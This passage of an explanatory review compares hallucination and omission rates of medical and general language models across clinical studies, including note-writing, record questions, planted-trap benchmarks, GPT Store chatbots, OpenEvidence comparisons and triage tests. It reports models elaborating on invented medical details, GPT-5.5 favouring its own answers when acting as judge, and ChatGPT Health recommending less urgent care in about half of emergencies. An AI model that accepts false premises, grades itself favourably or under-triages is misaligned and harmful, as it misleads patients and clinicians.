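A product could instead hide answers below some level of stated confidence. Boie and colleagues point out that this also hides some correct answers. The method works only if stated confidence is lower for wrong answers than for correct ones. Llama OpenBio's was slightly higher for wrong answers on average, so hiding its lowest-confidence answers would probably have done little to make the rest more reliable.

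## Errors in clinical tasks and in use

Outside exams, doctors may ask a model to write up a consultation, find something in a patient's record or advise on treatment, and they often supply the relevant text. Most studies of such work test general models that follow written instructions. The few that include specialist models do not also test their base models, so they are better evidence of how often errors occur than of how tuning affects those errors.

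### Notes written from consultations

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write clinical notes from transcripts of mock primary-care consultations. They prompted the model but did not tune it. Using the CREOLA review platform, two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript and looked for relevant statements the note had left out. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if, uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

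| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of errors) | 286 (17% of errors) |
| Major errors per 100 notes (calculated) | 19 | 64 |

Asgari and colleagues stress that a hallucination was more likely to be major than an omission. But omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. The 3.45% omission rate also understates how common omissions were, because it is a share of everything said in the consultation, including remarks that don't need to be in a note.

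About 43% of the hallucinations were fabrications, and another 30% were negations, in which the note negated a relevant fact. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan, the part of a note that contains the next steps for colleagues and patients.

The 1.47% is an average over 18 experiments of 25 notes each, and the results depended heavily on the instructions. One prompt produced 4 major hallucinations. The number fell to 1 when the prompt was revised to ask for important negative findings, such as the absence of fever, and to let the model mark missing information as unknown. When GPT-4 had to extract a list of facts from the transcript before writing the note, it produced 25 major and 29 minor hallucinations, more than a quarter of all those in the study.

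Clinicians wrote the notes in another of the 18 experiments, so the overall rate apparently includes some human errors. Their notes contained slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions.

Asgari and colleagues report that their best prompts produced fewer errors and omissions than the published human rate of one error and four omissions per note. They compare GPT-4's major errors with human errors of every kind, which makes the model look better. With minor errors included, one of their best versions still averaged only about 0.1 hallucinations and 2 omissions per note. Both rates might be higher on new consultations, because the researchers appear to have refined their prompts on the same transcripts they used for scoring. All of them worked for Tortus AI, whose product had used the earliest prompts, and they report no funding for the study.

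### A medical model reading hospital records

BioMistral-7B, one of the ten medical models that Jeong and colleagues compared with their base models, did much worse with hospital records. *Med-HEAL* (Liao, Franco and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 962 questions about real discharge summaries, which it was given along with the questions. GPT-4o compared its replies with reference answers and marked 348 (36.2%) wrong.

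In one reply, BioMistral correctly reported that a patient's haemoglobin had gone from 9.0 to 11.6, then stated that it had not improved. In another, it attributed a fracture to a fall, although the record attributed it to a drug. GPT-4o classified 82% of the wrong answers as having incomplete reasoning and only 5% as having fabricated sources. These reasoning errors resemble those that physicians found in Kim and colleagues' study.

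Liao and colleagues also tested four general models and tried a self-critique procedure. Each model checked its own answer for an error, rewrote the answer if it found one, and then chose which version to keep. The accuracies in the table are corrected for mistakes by the GPT-4o judge.

| Model | First answer | After self-critique |
|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B (medical) | 48.1% | 50.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 76.9% | 85.9% |
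| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.6% | 92.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.1% | 94.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.3% | 98.0% |

BioMistral's gain could be due to chance. The model was poor at identifying its own mistakes and often produced unrelated biomedical text instead, which the researchers think it learned in its medical training.

The gap between BioMistral and the others is probably also due to BioMistral's limit of about 4,000 tokens at a time, which long records can fill. Its uncorrected accuracy was 74% with one discharge summary and 39% with three. Its base model has the same limit, but Liao and colleagues did not test that model. They had also chosen BioMistral partly because they expected it to hallucinate.

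The correction is uncertain because it relies on 100 answers checked by medical students, who found only 13 wrong. Applying it to BioMistral's original accuracy of 63.8% would give about 60%, so the 48.1% presumably comes from a separate run.

*Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found a similar ranking with newer models. MedGemma 27B often came second, but the other medical models did not beat several general models. The medical and general models were again not matched pairs, so the paper does not present this result as evidence against medical tuning.

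### Invented details and planted traps

Other tests contain deliberate errors. *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 300 simulated patient cases, each containing one invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or medical condition. An answer counted as a hallucination if the model elaborated on the invented detail.

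The models hallucinated in 66% of answers on average. A prompt written to reduce hallucination lowered the average to 44%. GPT-4o had the lowest rates, at 53% without that prompt and 23% with it. Removing the randomness from the models' choice of words made no significant difference.

Every case contained an invented detail, so these results do not show whether the warning also led models to question real tests and conditions. Such doubts could be a nuisance in a clinic, where nearly every test a doctor mentions is real.

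*New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025), by the same group, tested GPT-5 on the same problem. According to a summary by OwnYourAI, an AI vendor, GPT-5 hallucinated in 65% of cases without the warning and 7.67% with it. If those figures are right, GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o without the warning and much better with it. GPT-5 could apparently detect most of the invented details, but it usually accepted them unless the prompt told it to be careful.

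*MHB* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider range of misleading prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro helped write the 4,695 cases in its Medical Hallucination Benchmark, and 60 physicians reviewed them. In one dialogue, a patient has severe chest pain and sweating. An assistant has already suggested that the cause may be stress, and the patient asks how best to rest. The model being tested should urge the patient to get emergency care. Other cases pair a real case report with a misleading question, such as one that asks for a tumour's "CRHI", an index that does not exist.

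Each case has about four marking criteria, and the hallucination rate is the share of criteria that a model fails. None of the six models had medical tuning. The two figures marked "about" are calculated from the others.

| Model | Dialogues | Case reports | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 16.5% | 34.6% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.7% | 32.3% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.4% | 36.0% | 38.8% |
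| GPT-4.1 | 35.7% | 53.3% | about 48% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.3% | about 48% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 51.3% | 62.4% | 59.0% |

A model can fail a criterion without making a false statement. The criteria for the CRHI question require the model to reject the index, avoid inventing values for it and discuss the patient's kidney function. A model that replied only that no such index exists would fail only the third criterion, giving it a hallucination rate of 33% on that case.

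The study used DeepSeek-R1 to grade answers, including its own, and tested Gemini on traps that it had helped generate. Either could have affected the ranking. The study had support from Ant Group, a Chinese technology company that employed several of the researchers, and from a provincial research programme.

### Why the rates differ so much

Published hallucination rates for medical summaries alone range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of such summaries. Much of the variation comes from how researchers count hallucinations.

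| Study | System | Text supplied | Unit counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | GPT-4, prompted | Consultation transcript | Sentence | 1.47% |
| Liao and colleagues | BioMistral-7B, medically trained | Discharge summaries | Whole answer | 36.2% |
| Omar and colleagues | Six models, prompted | Case with an invented detail | Whole answer | 66%, or 44% with a warning |
| Lu and colleagues | Six general models, prompted | Dialogue or case report with a trap | Marking criterion | 29.1% to 59.0% |

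The notes in the CREOLA study averaged 29 sentences. If each sentence independently had a 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, the share of notes with at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.0147)^29 = 35%

The same results could therefore be reported as errors in 1.47% of sentences or in about a third of notes. The true share of notes was probably lower, because the worst prompts produced notes with several errors each, but it would still be far closer to the rates for whole answers than the sentence rate is.

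The difficulty of the cases matters at least as much. An evaluation in which every case contains a trap measures how a model responds to traps, but not how often they occur in practice. If one real query in 100 mentioned an invented medical test and a model elaborated on it in 66% of those queries, fewer than one answer in 100 would contain this type of error.

Supplying the source text helps mainly when the task is to restate it. The models in the Medical Hallucination Benchmark had the case reports and still failed about a third to nearly two-thirds of the criteria, because the questions asked for information that the reports did not contain. A good answer had to say that it was missing. Qwen got worse at this when Zhong and colleagues tuned it on medical flashcards, so a medical model might do worse on such questions even if it summarised ordinary notes well. No one has yet compared a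 matched pair of general and medical models on both this benchmark and CREOLA's transcripts.

### Chatbots in a public store

Most people who ask a chatbot about their health will not use a research prompt. Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood (2026), in *Do No Harm?*, audited the medical chatbots in OpenAI's GPT Store, where users publish versions of ChatGPT customised with their own instructions and tools, without training the underlying model. The researchers found 6,233 of these chatbots in January 2026 and tested the 1,000 with the most conversations and 500 less popular ones.

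Each chatbot received an exam case from MedQA five times. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the replies from 0 to 1 on five criteria: consistency with the question, factual accuracy, completeness, reliability of citations and justification of the reasoning. The overall score is the average of the five scores.

About 25% of the chatbots scored 0.8 or lower, which Ogundoyin and colleagues interpret as low factual accuracy. This figure doesn't measure how many answers were false. The cut-off is also strict, since a reply that was perfect on four criteria but scored zero for its citations would get exactly 0.8. Five chatbots scored zero because they declined to give medical advice, so the most cautious replies ranked lowest.

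The chatbots' scores had almost no correlation with their number of conversations or reviews. Ogundoyin and colleagues conclude that users rarely notice or penalise clinical errors. This is plausible, but the researchers seem to have tested each chatbot on only one case, which may make the scores too noisy to reveal a relationship. Also, 91% of the medical chatbots in the store had no ratings, so ratings could not guide most users.

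The audit also tested ten open models, mostly medical, which averaged 0.46 compared with 0.92 for the store's chatbots. Galactica, the general scientific model from which GeoGalactica was made, scored highest of the ten at 0.65. ChatDoctor, tuned on conversations between patients and doctors, scored lowest at 0.20. The open models date from 2022 to 2024, and the audit did not include their base models, so the gap has the same possible explanations as the one in Kim and colleagues' study. The published results may contain an error, because MedAlpaca and Apollo have identical values to four decimal places on three of the four measures.

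### Two opposite verdicts on OpenEvidence

Researchers at NYU Langone, a New York medical centre, conducted the study in which general models beat OpenEvidence and UpToDate. The first version, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* by Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), used 1,000 benchmark questions. According to the review file for the final version, *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (2026), one peer reviewer found "fundamental flaws" in the study's design and reasoning. Spichak reports that reviewers were concerned that general models had learned the benchmark answers in training. The researchers then added the 100 questions from practising physicians.

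OpenEvidence asked *Nature Medicine* to retract the paper. It alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying the researchers had wanted access to its system for their own medical AI and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, told Spichak they stood by the results and had disclosed their interests as the journal required. UpToDate objected that the sample was small and could not be reproduced, and that the study lacked a rigorous clinical standard for correct answers. The researchers had published only examples of the 100 physician questions.

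A second study reached the opposite result. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, had 149 American physicians compare pairs of answers to 620 questions that doctors had typed into OpenEvidence. The physicians judged questions in their own specialties and did not know which system had written each answer. The main measure is

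win difference = (wins − losses) ÷ comparisons

It runs from −100% for a system that always loses to 100% for one that always wins.

| System | Accuracy | Clinical usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 24.7% | 29.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5% | −13.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1% | −19.4% |

OpenEvidence supplied the questions and sent out the surveys, and Spichak reports that it also paid the physicians. None of the researchers worked for the company. OpenEvidence's questions may suit its product, but that can't explain the whole result, because it also led on 187 questions from HealthBench, though its win difference for accuracy was smaller there, at 14.1%. Its lead was also smaller among physicians who did not have an account with the company.

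The ratings are a weak guide to factual errors. Physicians took a median of about two minutes to compare two answers on five qualities, so they had little time to look anything up. Every system did better on accuracy when its answer was the longer one, and GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons. OpenEvidence's largest lead, 38.8%, was in source quality, but the main analysis hid the citations, so physicians had to judge the sources from the text alone.

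Feng and colleagues also had the three general models judge the same pairs. The models mostly agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best, but differed on the rest of the ranking, and GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. The NYU study may have similar problems, because it used a panel of three AI models to mark its benchmark answers.

The two studies used different questions and different versions of the general models, so both results could be correct for what they measured. Neither study isolates the effect of medical tuning. Feng and colleagues attribute OpenEvidence's lead to "targeted engineering and customization", which covers far more than training.

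### When patients rely on the answers

Doctors can at least check an answer against their own knowledge. In *MEDHALU*, Agarwal, Jin and colleagues tested how well other people can spot errors. They had GPT-3.5 write answers to health questions, with deliberate errors in about three-quarters of them. Thirty people with medical training and thirty without then judged samples of the answers. The table shows how often each group, and GPT-4, correctly decided whether an answer contained an error.

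| Source of the questions | Medical experts | Laypeople | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles on a health website | 81% | 67% | 57% |
| Questions about medicines | 73% | 58% | 55% |
| Questions sent to a medical library | 59% | 51% | 57% |

Someone who called every answer false would have been right about 74% of the time, more often than the laypeople in any of the three groups. But the errors were artificial (one answer blamed pneumonia on cold air and dairy products), and mistakes a current model makes by itself may be harder to spot.

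An answer can also be dangerous even if it contains no invented facts. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health tool, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes a test of the tool on 60 cases written by clinicians, each presented under 16 conditions. The tool recommended less urgent care than needed in 52% of the emergencies, including cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

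Whether such errors harm patients depends on how people use the answers. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a Boston research and education centre, told Spichak that he regards OpenEvidence and UpToDate as reference works and would not necessarily expect them to affect outcomes. He looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence and asks a general model for a second opinion on difficult cases. A wrong dose and a wrong diagnosis require different checks, so a clinic trial would need to record which errors doctors caught as well as how many the model made.
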